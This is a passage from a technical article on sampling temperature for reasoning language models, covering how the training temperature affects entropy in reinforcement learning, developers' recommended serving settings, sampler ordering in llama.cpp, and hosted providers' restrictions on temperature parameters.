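| Trained at 1.0 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 45.7 |

The AIME scores are averages over 64 attempts per problem, which Liu and colleagues say gives a standard deviation of 0.7 points on AIME 2024. The 3-point advantage of temperature 0.85 over 0.6 on that exam is therefore unlikely to be sampling noise. The advantage of 0.85 over 1.0 is less certain, since it shrinks to 0.1 points on AIME 2025. The table also includes only one trained model per temperature, and repeating a training run might give different scores.

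Entropy changed differently in each run. At a temperature of 0.6, it began at about 0.15 and never reached 0.2. At 0.85, it rose from 0.26 to about 0.38. At 1.0, it started highest, at about 0.4, and fell to 0.22. From these and other trials, Liu and colleagues derived the rule of thumb that the temperature should keep entropy near 0.3, measured after dividing the logits by that temperature.

The decline at 1.0 is surprising if a higher temperature is supposed to protect entropy. Liu and colleagues conjecture that early rewards, which were 3 to 4 per cent lower than at 0.85, pushed the model toward the choices it already made well. A related possible explanation, based on the rescaling argument, is that a policy that loses reward because its sampler is too random can recover some of it by widening the gaps between its logits, which cancels part of the temperature's effect. If so, training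 at a higher temperature sharpens the model's underlying distribution, and serving the model at 0.6 would sharpen it further.

For code, the best temperature may be higher. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 in reinforcement learning on programming problems with an 8-billion-parameter model. Lower temperatures gave steadier entropy but worse results. According to the paper, high temperatures risk an entropy explosion, in which the policy becomes steadily more random.

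By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) deliberately used high temperature to disrupt training on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and found that this substantially weakened the gains. Its measure of activity inside the network also peaked higher at a temperature of 0.6 than at 1.0 midway through training. GSM8K problems need far shorter solutions than AIME problems, and a model that already solves most of them probably has less to gain from unusual attempts.

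The same temperature affects different models differently, so no single value could reconcile all these results. In ByteDance Seed's *Seed's Open-Source RL Recipe Makes 4B Model Rival 235B on Math Reasoning*, a temperature of 1.0 was much too high for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and slightly too low for Qwen3 models. The Skywork experiment also started from a distilled model, but its result doesn't contradict this because He and colleagues tested no temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0.

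### Remedies that leave the temperature alone

Developers can also reduce entropy collapse by changing the trainer. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, changed the clipping rule. Under the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, a token with probability 0.9 can rise to 0.999 without reaching the upper limit, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. But training stops raising the probability of a token that starts at 0.01 once it reaches 0.012. The usual rule therefore holds back the unlikely tokens needed for exploration.

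DAPO's change, called Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one unchanged. Even a small increase in the limit compounds over many batches. If a token starts with a probability of one in 10,000 and rises by the maximum allowed in each batch, it would reach about 0.4 per cent after twenty batches with a limit of 1.2, and about 1.9 per cent with a limit of 1.3. DAPO doesn't loosen the lower limit because that would let updates push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. In DAPO's experiments, the change kept entropy higher and the samples more varied.

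*Tricks or Traps* also found that a higher upper limit can reduce the loss of entropy, at least in models that have already had instruction training, but it notes that practitioners lack guidance on when to raise the limit and how far. DeepSeek used a much higher limit for DeepSeek-R1, with a clipping parameter of 10, which lets the ratio rise to 11. The company reports that lower values cut off the gradients of many tokens, while higher ones can make training unstable.

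Another approach adds a bonus for entropy to the training objective. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) reviews evidence that this doesn't work consistently in language models. In experiments by He and colleagues, the bonus's effect depended heavily on the data, which made its size hard to choose, so they adjusted it automatically. When entropy is below 0.2, the software raises the bonus coefficient by 0.005 at each step. Above 0.2, it lowers the coefficient and switches the bonus off. They also found that entropy collapses faster when each batch is used for several updates instead of one.

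Some techniques address only the groups of rollouts that provide no training signal. DAPO discards problems on which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, and *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used this filtering with Clip-Higher for long training runs. Filtering keeps each batch informative, but it can't restore solutions that the policy no longer generates.

All of these methods work at any training temperature, so a developer who wants to train and serve at 1.0 can use them to resist collapse instead of raising the temperature.

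### Temperatures that change during training

If the policy sharpens as it learns, its rollouts become less varied at a fixed temperature. An, Xie and colleagues built the training recipe in *POLARIS* (2025) around this observation. Before training, they ran each starting model at a range of temperatures and measured its accuracy and the diversity of its rollouts, defined as the share of four-word sequences that were unique. As the temperature increased, diversity rose, while accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell. They used this pattern to define three temperature zones.

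For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, An and colleagues found that accuracy was high and stable at temperatures between 0.6 and 1.4, which they call the robust generation zone. In the controlled exploration zone, from 1.4 to about 1.55, accuracy dropped slightly while diversity continued to increase. Above that, in the performance collapse zone, the model began to write noise. They recommend serving a model in the robust zone but starting its training at the temperature where accuracy just begins to decline. This temperature was 1.4 for Qwen3-4B and only 0.7 for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They report that starting at the more usual 0.6 or 1.0 gave worse results.

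After each training stage, they tested several temperatures again and chose the one that restored the earlier diversity score.

| Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLARIS-7B | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| POLARIS-4B | 1.4 | 1.45 | 1.5 |

The rising schedule outperformed a run at constant temperature and led to longer reasoning. The finished 4B model scored 79.4 on AIME 2025, compared with 65.6 for Qwen3-4B. The recipe also included harder training problems and a method for lengthening the reasoning, so this gain doesn't measure the effect of the temperature schedule alone.

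DeepSeek lowered the temperature between the two reinforcement-learning stages of DeepSeek-R1. According to the *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the first stage used a rollout temperature of 1 with 16 attempts per question, as did the experimental DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The second stage, which lasted 1,700 steps, used 0.7 because higher temperatures at that point produced incoherent text. The paper doesn't give scores for a second stage run at any other temperature.

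The second stage added general requests, where a reward model judges the answer instead of a checker, only in its last 400 steps, so they probably don't explain the drop in temperature to 0.7. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek also fine-tuned the model again between the two stages, on a mixture of reasoning and other texts. This could have changed the scale of the logits, in which case a temperature of 1 before the fine-tuning and 0.7 after it would not be comparable. The drop therefore doesn't contradict POLARIS, which raised the temperature through successive rounds of reinforcement learning on math.

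Other methods vary the temperature within a batch or within one solution. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies* samples answers to every problem at several temperatures at once, so that useful rollouts remain available even if the best temperature changes during training. *Let it Calm* (2025) starts each rollout hot and cools it, on the principle that exploration is most useful early in a solution. The temperature for token t is

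$$\tau_t = \max\{1 + \tau_{\max} - e^{t/d},\ \tau_{\min}\}$$

where d controls how quickly it falls. With a starting temperature of 1.2 and d at 10,000, the sampler reaches 1.0 after about 1,800 tokens. The method increases d during training, up to 40,000, because responses get longer.

Two papers from February 2026 let the system learn the temperature. The method in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* reuses existing rollouts to decide which temperatures to favour, so it needs no additional sampling, and the paper reports consistent improvements on math benchmarks. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* uses reinforcement learning to train two policies together, one that chooses the tokens and one that sets the temperature for each token based on the network's internal state. The paper argues that turning points in the reasoning benefit from a high temperature and factual tokens need a low one, which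 no fixed schedule can provide.

These methods make it harder to serve a model at its training temperature, because training uses more than one. POLARIS-4B trained at three temperatures, and each *Let it Calm* rollout uses a continuous range. To reproduce the training conditions, an operator would have to copy the temperature schedule, which can't be specified by a single temperature value in a request.

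### Crossing training and serving temperatures

To find out whether a model is fitted to its training temperature, a researcher has to vary both settings. The smallest such experiment trains the same starting model at 0.6 and at 1.0, and then tests both trained models at both temperatures. If S with subscripts a and b is the score of the model trained at a and served at b, the useful quantity is

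$$I = (S_{0.6,\,0.6} - S_{0.6,\,1.0}) - (S_{1.0,\,0.6} - S_{1.0,\,1.0})$$

The first bracket is the drop in score when the model trained at 0.6 is served at 1.0 instead of 0.6, and the second is the same drop for the model trained at 1.0. If both models do better at 0.6 by the same amount, the brackets are equal and I is zero. A positive value means that the model trained at the lower temperature loses more at the higher one, as expected if training fits a model to its sampling temperature. The evidence for this fit would be clearest if each model scored highest at its own training temperature.

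None of the reinforcement-learning comparisons appears to test every combination of training and serving temperature. He and colleagues evaluated both of their models at 0.6, which they describe as a way to make the comparison fair. This shows which training temperature produces better weights for serving at 0.6, but not how either model would have done at 1.0. Liu and colleagues tested their starting model at all three temperatures and found 0.6 best on average. Its AIME 2025 score was 48.4 at 0.6, 46.3 at 0.85 and 45.4 at 1.0. They then used 0.6 as the default for the trained models, and reported three of the nine possible combinations of training and serving temperature.

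Of those three models, only the one trained at 0.6 was served at its training temperature, and it scored lowest on all four benchmarks, though by only 0.1 points on LiveCodeBench v6. The Skywork result has the same pattern. A model served at its training temperature can therefore do worse than one served at a different temperature, if the training temperature was poor for learning. But the model trained at 0.85 might have scored higher still when served at 0.85, so these results don't rule out that a given model does best at the temperature it was trained at.

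Several studies vary the serving temperature and something else about the training. An and colleagues found that after 800 steps of reinforcement learning, both the robust zone and the exploration zone had moved toward higher temperatures, as one would expect if training widens the gaps between logits. They tested the finished 4B model at 1.4, close to its final training temperature of 1.5. However, the study followed only one training schedule, and the same shift might have occurred after training at a constant 0.7.

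*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found a similar shift by comparing a base model with a version trained with reinforcement learning. The base model's performance dropped at temperatures above 1.0, while the trained model's stayed fairly stable. On one set of competition problems, the trained model had an entropy of 0.22 at temperature 0.6. Raising its temperature to 0.9 increased its entropy to 0.47, roughly the base model's entropy at 0.6. Reinforcement learning had made the policy sharper, and a 50 per cent increase in temperature roughly offset this.

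A model's response to serving temperature also depends on how it was trained. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) studied a method that trains a model to be more certain without checking its answers against known solutions. These models' average scores over 16 runs and four math benchmarks fell steadily as the serving temperature rose, whereas the scores of models trained by reinforcement learning often improved. The experiment compares training methods, so it does not show how training temperature affects the result.

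*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) comes closest to a crossed design. It fine-tunes a model to imitate its own sampled solutions to programming problems. The paper proves that, if the imitation is perfect and truncation leaves the same set of tokens, the training and serving temperatures multiply to give an effective temperature. For example, a model that imitates its own samples from T = 1.5 ends up with logits divided by 1.5, so serving it at 0.6 has the same effect as serving the original model at 0.9. The paper reports that its experiments are consistent with this result.

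In this kind of fine-tuning, a higher training temperature requires a lower serving temperature to keep the product of the two the same. In reinforcement learning, the best serving temperature should instead rise with the training temperature if the trainer divides the logits by the sampling temperature and training runs long enough, because the weights then compensate for the sampler. Short runs may show no clear relationship.

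A convincing test would need more than four scores. If each score had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, as in Liu and colleagues' AIME 2024 results, sampling noise would give the interaction estimate a standard deviation of 1.4. Variation between training runs would add to that. Most of the compute goes to training, though, and Liu and colleagues already had the three trained models, so they could have filled the six missing cells with only more evaluation.

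## What developers of open-weight models recommend

No experiment has settled how training and serving temperatures interact, so most operators rely on the developer's advice. Developers of open-weight models give this advice in three places: the model card, which describes the model on a download site such as Hugging Face; the technical report, which explains how the developer trained and tested the model; and a configuration file, which comes with the weights and supplies default settings to the software that runs them.

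These documents are good evidence of what a developer advised on a particular date, but much weaker evidence that the advice is right. A developer might recommend 0.6 because it compared ten temperatures, because it trained at 0.6, or because its last model used 0.6. If the card gives only the number, readers can't tell which reason applies.

Other sites also copy model cards, and the copies don't always match the files they accompany. Unsloth's *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF* is a Qwen model converted for llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. Its page includes Qwen's note that the repository holds weights in the format of Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is true of Qwen's original files but not of Unsloth's conversion.

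### The recommended values

DeepSeek and Qwen (the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba) have published recommended settings for several generations of reasoning models. Besides temperature, top-p and top-k, their advice covers min-p and the presence penalty. Min-p removes every token whose probability is below a given fraction of the most likely token's, so a value of 0 switches it off. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has already appeared. Qwen uses "thinking" for the mode in which the model reasons before it answers.

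| Model and use | Date | Settings | Stated reason | Training temperature, where disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | T 0.6 (range 0.5–0.7); top-p 0.95 in benchmarks | Prevents endless repetition or incoherent output | 1.0, then 0.7 |
| Models distilled from R1 | January 2025 | Same as R1 | Same as R1 | No rollouts of their own |
| QwQ-32B | March 2025 | T 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20–40, min-p 0 | Avoids the endless repetitions of greedy decoding | – |
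| Qwen3, thinking | April 2025 | T 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20, min-p 0 | Greedy decoding can cause worse performance and endless repetitions | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | T 0.6 in DeepSeek's own web and app services; top-p 0.95 in benchmarks | – | – |
| Qwen3.6, thinking, general tasks | 2026 | T 1.0, top-p 0.95, top-k 20, min-p 0, presence penalty 0 | – | – |
| Qwen3.6, thinking, precise coding | 2026 | T 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20, min-p 0 | – | – |
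| Qwen3.6, no thinking, reasoning tasks | 2026 | T 1.0, top-p 0.95, top-k 20, min-p 0, presence penalty 1.5 | – | – |

On the card for *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek asks operators to use its recommended settings, including a temperature of 0.6, for the whole series, including in benchmarks. The series includes six smaller models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on samples from R1. These models learned by imitation and have no rollout temperature of their own to match, so DeepSeek probably chose 0.6 because the outputs looked good at that temperature, not because it reproduced the conditions of training.

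Most of the reasons in the table are for avoiding greedy decoding. On its *QwQ-32B* card, Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 "instead of Greedy decoding to avoid endless repetitions". The Qwen3 card on Hugging Face has a similar warning, with "DO NOT" in capitals. If these warnings are right, they rule out a temperature of 0, but they give no reason to prefer 0.6 to 1.0. Only DeepSeek's range for R1 has an explicit upper limit, and the R1 card doesn't report how often the model repeated itself or became incoherent outside that range.

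DeepSeek's paper on *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that evaluating models with greedy decoding led to more repetition and large differences between checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. DeepSeek therefore sampled between 4 and 64 answers per question at a temperature of 0.6 and averaged the scores. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of solving each of the 30 problems in an AIME competition. Its score on a single sampled run would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, but the average of 64 runs would have one of only 0.9. Averaging doesn't help with greedy decoding, because every run gives the same answer, and a slight change in the weights can turn that answer from right to wrong. This is a good reason to evaluate models at a temperature above zero, but it matters little to an operator who needs one answer to one question.

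Usage advice can also be a workaround for a weakness that the developer later fixes. DeepSeek first told operators of R1 to avoid system prompts and to start every response with the marker that opens the model's reasoning, because the model sometimes skipped the reasoning. NVIDIA's *deepseek-r1-0528* (2025), which reproduces DeepSeek's card for the May 2025 update, lists both instructions as no longer needed. DeepSeek kept its recommended temperature of 0.6 for its benchmarks and reports using the same value in its own web and app services.

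Qwen revised its sampling advice for QwQ-32B in an update that changed only the model card and the configuration file. The original card recommended a top-k of 40 for complex tasks such as math and coding, and 20 for other questions. The update replaced this with a general range of 20 to 40 and raised the default in the configuration file from 20 to 40. Qwen also dropped "enhance diversity" from its reasons for avoiding greedy decoding. The revised card still didn't mention min-p, and Qwen added the instruction to set it to 0 later. Since the weights and the sampler used in training hadn't changed, Qwen must have learned more about running the model or simply changed its mind.

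### Comparing serving with training

DeepSeek-R1 is the only model in the table with a disclosed training temperature, but several models from published training experiments can be compared in the same way. The last column divides the serving temperature by the training temperature because that ratio remains meaningful if a developer rescales the logits. A ratio below 1 means that the sampler is sharper in serving than in training.

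| Model | Last training temperature | Serving or test temperature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| POLARIS-4B | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.93 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, trial at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, trial at 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, trial at 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

In most of these cases the serving temperature is lower than the training temperature, and in none is it higher. DeepSeek benchmarked its own models at a different temperature from the one used in training, which is inconsistent with a rule that a reasoning model must be served exactly as it was trained. The difference is larger for R1-Zero than for R1. If R1 gives two tokens probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent at its final training temperature of 0.7, serving it at 0.6 changes them to 93 and 7 per cent. R1-Zero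 was trained at 1.0 for all 10,400 steps, and at 0.6 the same split becomes 97.5 and 2.5 per cent. DeepSeek's recommended range for R1 extends up to 0.7, so the advice is compatible with a weaker claim that a model should be served near its training temperature, although DeepSeek doesn't connect the two numbers. R1-Zero's larger gap is harder to reconcile with even that claim.

Only the AceReason-Nemotron trial at temperature 0.6 had training and serving settings that matched exactly, and it scored lowest of the three AceReason-Nemotron trials. Operators choosing between models therefore shouldn't treat a match as a sign of quality.

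Qwen's general setting for Qwen3.6 and Moonshot's recommendation for Kimi-K2.5 are both temperature 1.0 with top-p 0.95. Neither company gives a training temperature with its recommendation. They may now serve their models as they trained them, since many developers sample their rollouts at 1.0. But a developer would also naturally choose 1.0 if it wanted to leave the logits unchanged, or if it had already built a different temperature into the weights.

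Even if the training and serving temperatures were both 1.0, truncation could still make the two policies differ. With top-p at 0.95, any token that has at least 95 per cent of the probability is the only one left, so the sampler always picks it. If a model gives its top token a probability of 96 per cent at each of a hundred steps, untruncated sampling at T = 1 will pick a different token about four times, while sampling with top-p 0.95 never will. Reasoning text contains many such steps, so serving with top-p 0.95 is a real change to the policy if the developer trained without truncation. DeepSeek's method for DeepSeek-V3.2 applies the sampler's truncation in the trainer, but this avoids the mismatch only if the serving software uses the same truncation.

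Qwen3.6 poses a different problem for the claim, because one set of weights has several recommended settings. Interfaze's *Qwen3.6-27B*, a copy of Qwen's model card, recommends a temperature of 1.0 for general tasks in thinking mode but 0.6 for precise coding tasks, such as web development. If Qwen sampled all its rollouts at one temperature, at least one of these recommendations departs from it. Both could match if Qwen trained on coding at 0.6 and on everything else at 1.0. Qwen is unlikely to have chosen this deliberately, since lower temperatures gave worse results when training on code in the Nemotron-Cascade experiments. A simpler explanation is that an odd token does more damage in exact code than in ordinary prose, so a lower temperature helps operators whatever the training temperature was.

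The recommendation for reasoning tasks without thinking departs further, with a presence penalty of 1.5. At temperature 1, this makes every token that has already appeared about 4.5 times less likely relative to one that hasn't. The penalty depends on the preceding text, so no temperature setting can reproduce its effect. A developer who trained without a presence penalty and serves with one is deliberately changing the policy to suppress repetition. On the QwQ-32B model card, Qwen warns that a higher presence penalty may occasionally cause language mixing and slightly reduce performance.

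The official setting can also be hard to find. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, a thread on the page for another Qwen3.6 model, PhilippeEiffel reported that two sections of the model's card recommended different parameters. An operator trying to follow the card would have had to guess which section was current.

These cases suggest that a model doesn't have to run at its training settings. Developers can still have good grounds for recommending a setting, because they can test the finished model. But such a recommendation is based on performance on particular tasks, so an operator with different tasks can reasonably test other values.

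### How the recommendation reaches the user

Most people who run an open-weight model never set a temperature themselves. They get the developer's recommended settings from generation_config.json, a text file that the developer uploads with the weights. For QwQ-32B, the file sets temperature to 0.6, top-p to 0.95, top-k to 40 and the repetition penalty to 1.0, which turns the penalty off. Transformers loads this file with the model and uses its values for any setting that the operator's program leaves out. Qwen's example program for QwQ-32B sets only a maximum length, so anyone who copies it gets the recommended sampling settings without seeing them.

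A developer can also change a program's behaviour remotely by updating the file. When Qwen raised top-k from 20 to 40, anyone who downloaded the new file got a slightly different sampler with the same weights. The effect was probably small, because top-p usually removes most of the top 40 candidates.

The defaults in this file apply only if the serving software uses them. Hosting companies and local programs often have their own defaults. The documentation for Microsoft Azure's *qwen-qwq-32b*, a hosted copy of QwQ-32B, gives a default temperature of 1.0. An operator who relied on that default would get noticeably more random output than at the temperature Qwen recommends. An application can also set its own temperature with every request, as the coding tool Aider did when it sent 0 to Kimi-K2.5.

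A local default can matter most when the developer forgot to mention the setting. Unsloth, which adapts open-weight models for local use, warned in its *QwQ-32B* guide that llama.cpp used a min-p of 0.1 by default. With two tokens in contention, this removes the less likely one whenever the other has more than about 91 per cent of the probability. An operator who copied the temperature, top-p and top-k from Qwen's original card could therefore still run a sampler that was closer to greedy decoding than Qwen intended. Unsloth told operators to set min-p to 0, though it found that 0.01 also worked well.

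### The order of the steps in QwQ-32B

Local software can apply the sampling steps in a different order even if every setting has the right value. Ewerlof's *Sampling args in llama-server* reports that llama.cpp's server program by default applies repetition penalties first, then several truncation rules, including top-k, top-p and min-p, and finally temperature. Top-p therefore acts on probabilities that temperature has not yet scaled, as in the order that Firebase documents. At T = 0.6, it keeps some unlikely tokens that it would remove if temperature came first.

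Sampler order became a practical issue soon after Qwen released QwQ-32B, when users complained of endless output and repeated passages. On March 7, Daniel and Michael (2025) published Unsloth's proposed fix in *Run QwQ-32B effectively + Bug Fixes*. They wrote that the problems did "not reflect the model's true quality" and gave llama.cpp users new instructions. Unsloth had noticed that many people tried to stop the repetition by raising the repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens already in the text. This seemed to make things worse under llama.cpp's default sampler order.

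Code has to repeat names, because a variable such as "pipes" must be written the same way every time. In the earlier three-token example, suppose A, with logit 2, is the correct name, and a penalty subtracts 2.5 because A has appeared before. A's logit falls to −0.5, below B's 1 and C's 0. If the sampler then applies top-k with k = 2, it removes A and keeps B and C, and C has a 16 per cent chance of being picked at T = 0.6.

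If top-k comes first, it keeps A and B and removes C. Dividing by the temperature of 0.6 then raises the two remaining logits to 3.3 and 1.7, and the penalty lowers A's to 0.8. A still has a 30 per cent chance of being sampled, and C has none. The penalty has less effect when it comes later because it can't bring back a token that truncation has already removed, and because the division by 0.6 no longer magnifies it.

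Unsloth's fix used the same principle, moving top-k, top-p, min-p and temperature ahead of DRY, a penalty on tokens that would extend a repeated sequence. To demonstrate it, Unsloth asked a version of QwQ-32B compressed to about four bits per weight to write a clone of the game Flappy Bird. Both runs used Qwen's temperature of 0.6, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 40, along with a repetition penalty of 1.1, a DRY penalty and the same random seed. With the new order, the model wrote a game that ran. With the default order, it looped somewhat and produced faulty code, including a reference to an undefined variable named "pipes". A repetition penalty of 1.5 produced invalid Python. Unsloth reports that the uncompressed model also failed without the new order when a repetition penalty was on, so compression alone doesn't explain the result.

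Unsloth presents only one prompt and seed, which is thin evidence that the fix helps in general. Individual runs can be misleading because sampling is random. For example, one user in a discussion on Qwen's page for the model blamed the recommended settings for messy output and stray tokens, then withdrew the complaint as a one-off.

The model may have improved because the repetition penalty was no longer applied, rather than because the samplers were in a better order. Ewerlof explains that a setting has no effect in llama.cpp if its step is missing from the list of samplers. His default list includes a "penalties" step, but Unsloth's replacement list does not. In a version of llama.cpp that handles the repetition penalty in this step, Unsloth's list would have switched the penalty off, even though the command still set it to 1.1. That explanation would fit Unsloth's observation that turning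 the repetition penalty off also works.

On either explanation, the failure came from a sampler Qwen hadn't recommended, since Qwen's configuration file leaves the repetition penalty off. Users had added the penalty to stop repetition, and the resulting errors looked like faults in the model. The safest first step for an operator is to remove the extra penalties, set min-p to 0 and check that the software applies every sampling step Qwen specifies.

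Unsloth's last suggestion for persistent repetition was very different from Qwen's advice: a temperature of 1.5 with min-p at 0.1, and top-p and top-k switched off. Min-p limits the risk of the high temperature because, in llama.cpp's order, it first removes every token less than a tenth as likely as the top one. Between two remaining tokens, odds of 10 to 1 become about 4.6 to 1 at a temperature of 1.5, compared with 46 to 1 at 0.6. Unsloth gives no results for this combination, so the suggestion doesn't show that QwQ-32B works well at 1.5, but someone running downloaded weights can test it.

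## Hosted models: from fixed values to removed parameters

The provider of a hosted model can enforce the sampling settings it recommends, which a company that publishes weights cannot do. OpenAI did this with its first reasoning model in September 2024. Anthropic followed in 2025 for requests that use reasoning, and in April 2026 for all requests to its new models. Google followed in July 2026. Some of these rules apply only when the model reasons and others apply to all requests, and that difference is a clue to why the companies made them.

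### OpenAI ties temperature to reasoning

According to its documentation for o1-preview, OpenAI fixed the number of answers per request at one and the frequency and presence penalties at zero, as well as fixing temperature and top-p. OpenAI described these as limits of the beta phase, but the limit on temperature outlasted it. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the API returned an error if a request set temperature or top-p, or asked for the log-probabilities of the model's tokens.

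In December 2025, OpenAI brought the controls back for some requests to GPT-5.2. Operators use a setting called reasoning effort to choose how much the model reasons. At the lowest value, "none", GPT-5.2 accepts temperature, top-p and requests for log-probabilities. At any other value, a request that includes one of them causes an error. OpenAI kept this rule for GPT-5.4.

So OpenAI can run these models at other temperatures, but it lets operators request them only when there is no chain of reasoning. One likely reason is the length of that chain. Suppose a changed setting adds a one-in-10,000 chance, at each token, of a choice that ruins the result. The chance of at least one such choice is then 2 per cent in a 200-token answer and 86 per cent in a 20,000-token chain of reasoning. Reasoning models can recover from some mistakes, so the real risk would be smaller, but it would still grow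 with length.

The other obvious explanation is that OpenAI trained the reasoning mode at a temperature of 1 and wants to serve it at the same temperature. But OpenAI presumably also used reinforcement learning on answers without reasoning, and it lets operators change the temperature for those. The training explanation therefore needs an extra assumption, such as that OpenAI trained the two modes differently or that a mismatch between training and serving temperatures does less harm in short texts. OpenAI doesn't give a training temperature with the rule, so the rule alone doesn't show whether this explanation is right.

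### Anthropic goes from one mode to every request

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, its first model with "extended thinking", on February 24, 2025. On the same day, it changed the default temperature for new prompts in its Console, the website where developers try out prompts, from 0 to 1, which was already the API's default. Until then, a developer who tuned a prompt at the Console's default and left temperature out of the finished program would have tested the prompt at temperature 0 and deployed it at 1.

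According to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, a request that uses thinking can't change temperature or top-k. Since May 22, 2025, it can set top-p to values from 0.95 to 1. For more than a year, Anthropic allowed temperature changes only in requests without thinking, the same restriction that OpenAI later applied to GPT-5.2.

The May 2025 update also lowered the default top-p for all models from 0.999 to 0.99. Anthropic said this would improve answers and reduce errors in tool calls. The change raised the maximum probability that top-p can discard at each step from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent, so it affects at most about nine tokens in a thousand, all of them unlikely. Anthropic's decision to make such a small change suggests that rare tokens were causing visible failures, particularly in tool calls, where one wrong character can make the call invalid. Operators who preferred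 the old behaviour could set top-p back to 0.999.

After that, each generation gave users less control over sampling. Claude Opus 4.1, released on August 5, 2025, accepted temperature or top-p but not both in the same request. Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, listed the same restriction as a breaking change, one that can stop existing programs from working.

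Claude Opus 4.7, released on April 16, 2026, treats requests with and without thinking the same way, which earlier models had not done. Either kind now fails if it sets a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic applied the same rule to Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28 and Claude Sonnet 5 on June 30. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, the rule also applies to that model, released on September 28. Anthropic extended it on October 7 to Claude Haiku 5.5, which it sells for high-volume work and for services that need fast replies. The previous version, Claude Haiku 4.5, had accepted these parameters.

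Operators can keep control of sampling settings by staying on an older model, but only while Anthropic offers it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 retires from Anthropic's API on November 30, 2026, and Anthropic recommends moving to Sonnet 5.5, which rejects custom sampling values. Sonnet 4.6 still accepted them in early November.

On August 20, 2026, Anthropic also released version 1.0 of its Python SDK, the library that Python programs use to call Claude. This version drops temperature, top-p and top-k from the Messages methods, the functions that send a conversation to the model. Anthropic described the parameters as long deprecated, meaning that it had already advised against using them. The library runs on the operator's side, so the change doesn't affect what the service accepts, and a program that builds its own web request can still send a temperature to an older model such as Sonnet 4.6.

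### Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot

In November 2025, Google let operators of Gemini 3 lower the temperature but warned that the model might loop if they did. In July 2026, it deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k, starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and its API now ignores them. The deprecation applies to all future Gemini releases, so it should cover Gemini 4. Google plans for later generations to return an error instead of ignoring the parameters. As worded, that rule would be stricter than Anthropic's, which still allows a program to send the default value.

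DeepSeek's service ignores temperature in thinking mode, but the company took a different approach with an earlier model that didn't reason. It accepted the operator's temperature and converted it into another one. The model card for DeepSeek-V3-0324, from March 2025, gives the conversion as

$$T_{\text{model}} = \begin{cases} 0.3\,T_{\text{API}} & \text{if } 0 \le T_{\text{API}} \le 1 \\ T_{\text{API}} - 0.7 & \text{if } 1 < T_{\text{API}} \le 2 \end{cases}$$

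DeepSeek explained that many programs call the API at the default temperature of 1.0, but that 0.3 suited the model best. The API therefore ran requests for 1.0 at 0.3. With the logits of 2, 1 and 0 from the three-token example, the first token would have a probability of 96 per cent instead of the 67 per cent an operator who asked for 1.0 would expect.

Moonshot did something similar for Kimi K2, which also had no reasoning mode. Its Anthropic-compatible interface, which let programs written for Claude switch to Kimi, multiplied the requested temperature by 0.6. A request for 1.0 therefore ran at 0.6, the value Moonshot recommended.

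Remapping temperature still lets the operator control randomness, because a higher setting still gives more random text. It changes only the scale, which was never comparable between models. It is most likely to mislead researchers who compare the hosted model with the downloaded weights at what they believe is the same temperature.

For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot stopped converting temperature values and fixed them instead. Its hosted service runs the model at 1.0 with thinking and 0.6 without, and returns an error for any other temperature. Moonshot probably wants to prevent bad results on its own service and the complaints that would follow. The restriction can't conceal anything about the model, since anyone can download Kimi K2.5 and run it at 0.8.

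| Date | Model | Rule for temperature | Does it apply without reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview | Fixed at 1 | The model always reasons |
| February 2025 | Claude with extended thinking | No changes | No |
| August 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5 | Error | No setting turns reasoning off |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Temperature or top-p, but not both | Yes |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 | Google recommends 1.0 | Google makes no distinction |
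| December 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5.2 | Error unless effort is "none" | No |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5, hosted by Moonshot | Error unless 1.0 with thinking or 0.6 without | Yes, at a different value |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Error for non-default values | Yes |
| July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Ignored | Yes |
| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Error for non-default values | Yes |

### What operators get instead

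Anthropic and Google both tell operators to replace sampling parameters with written instructions. Anthropic advises operators using Claude Sonnet 5 to remove the parameters and "use prompting to guide the model's behavior", and its *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* repeats this advice.

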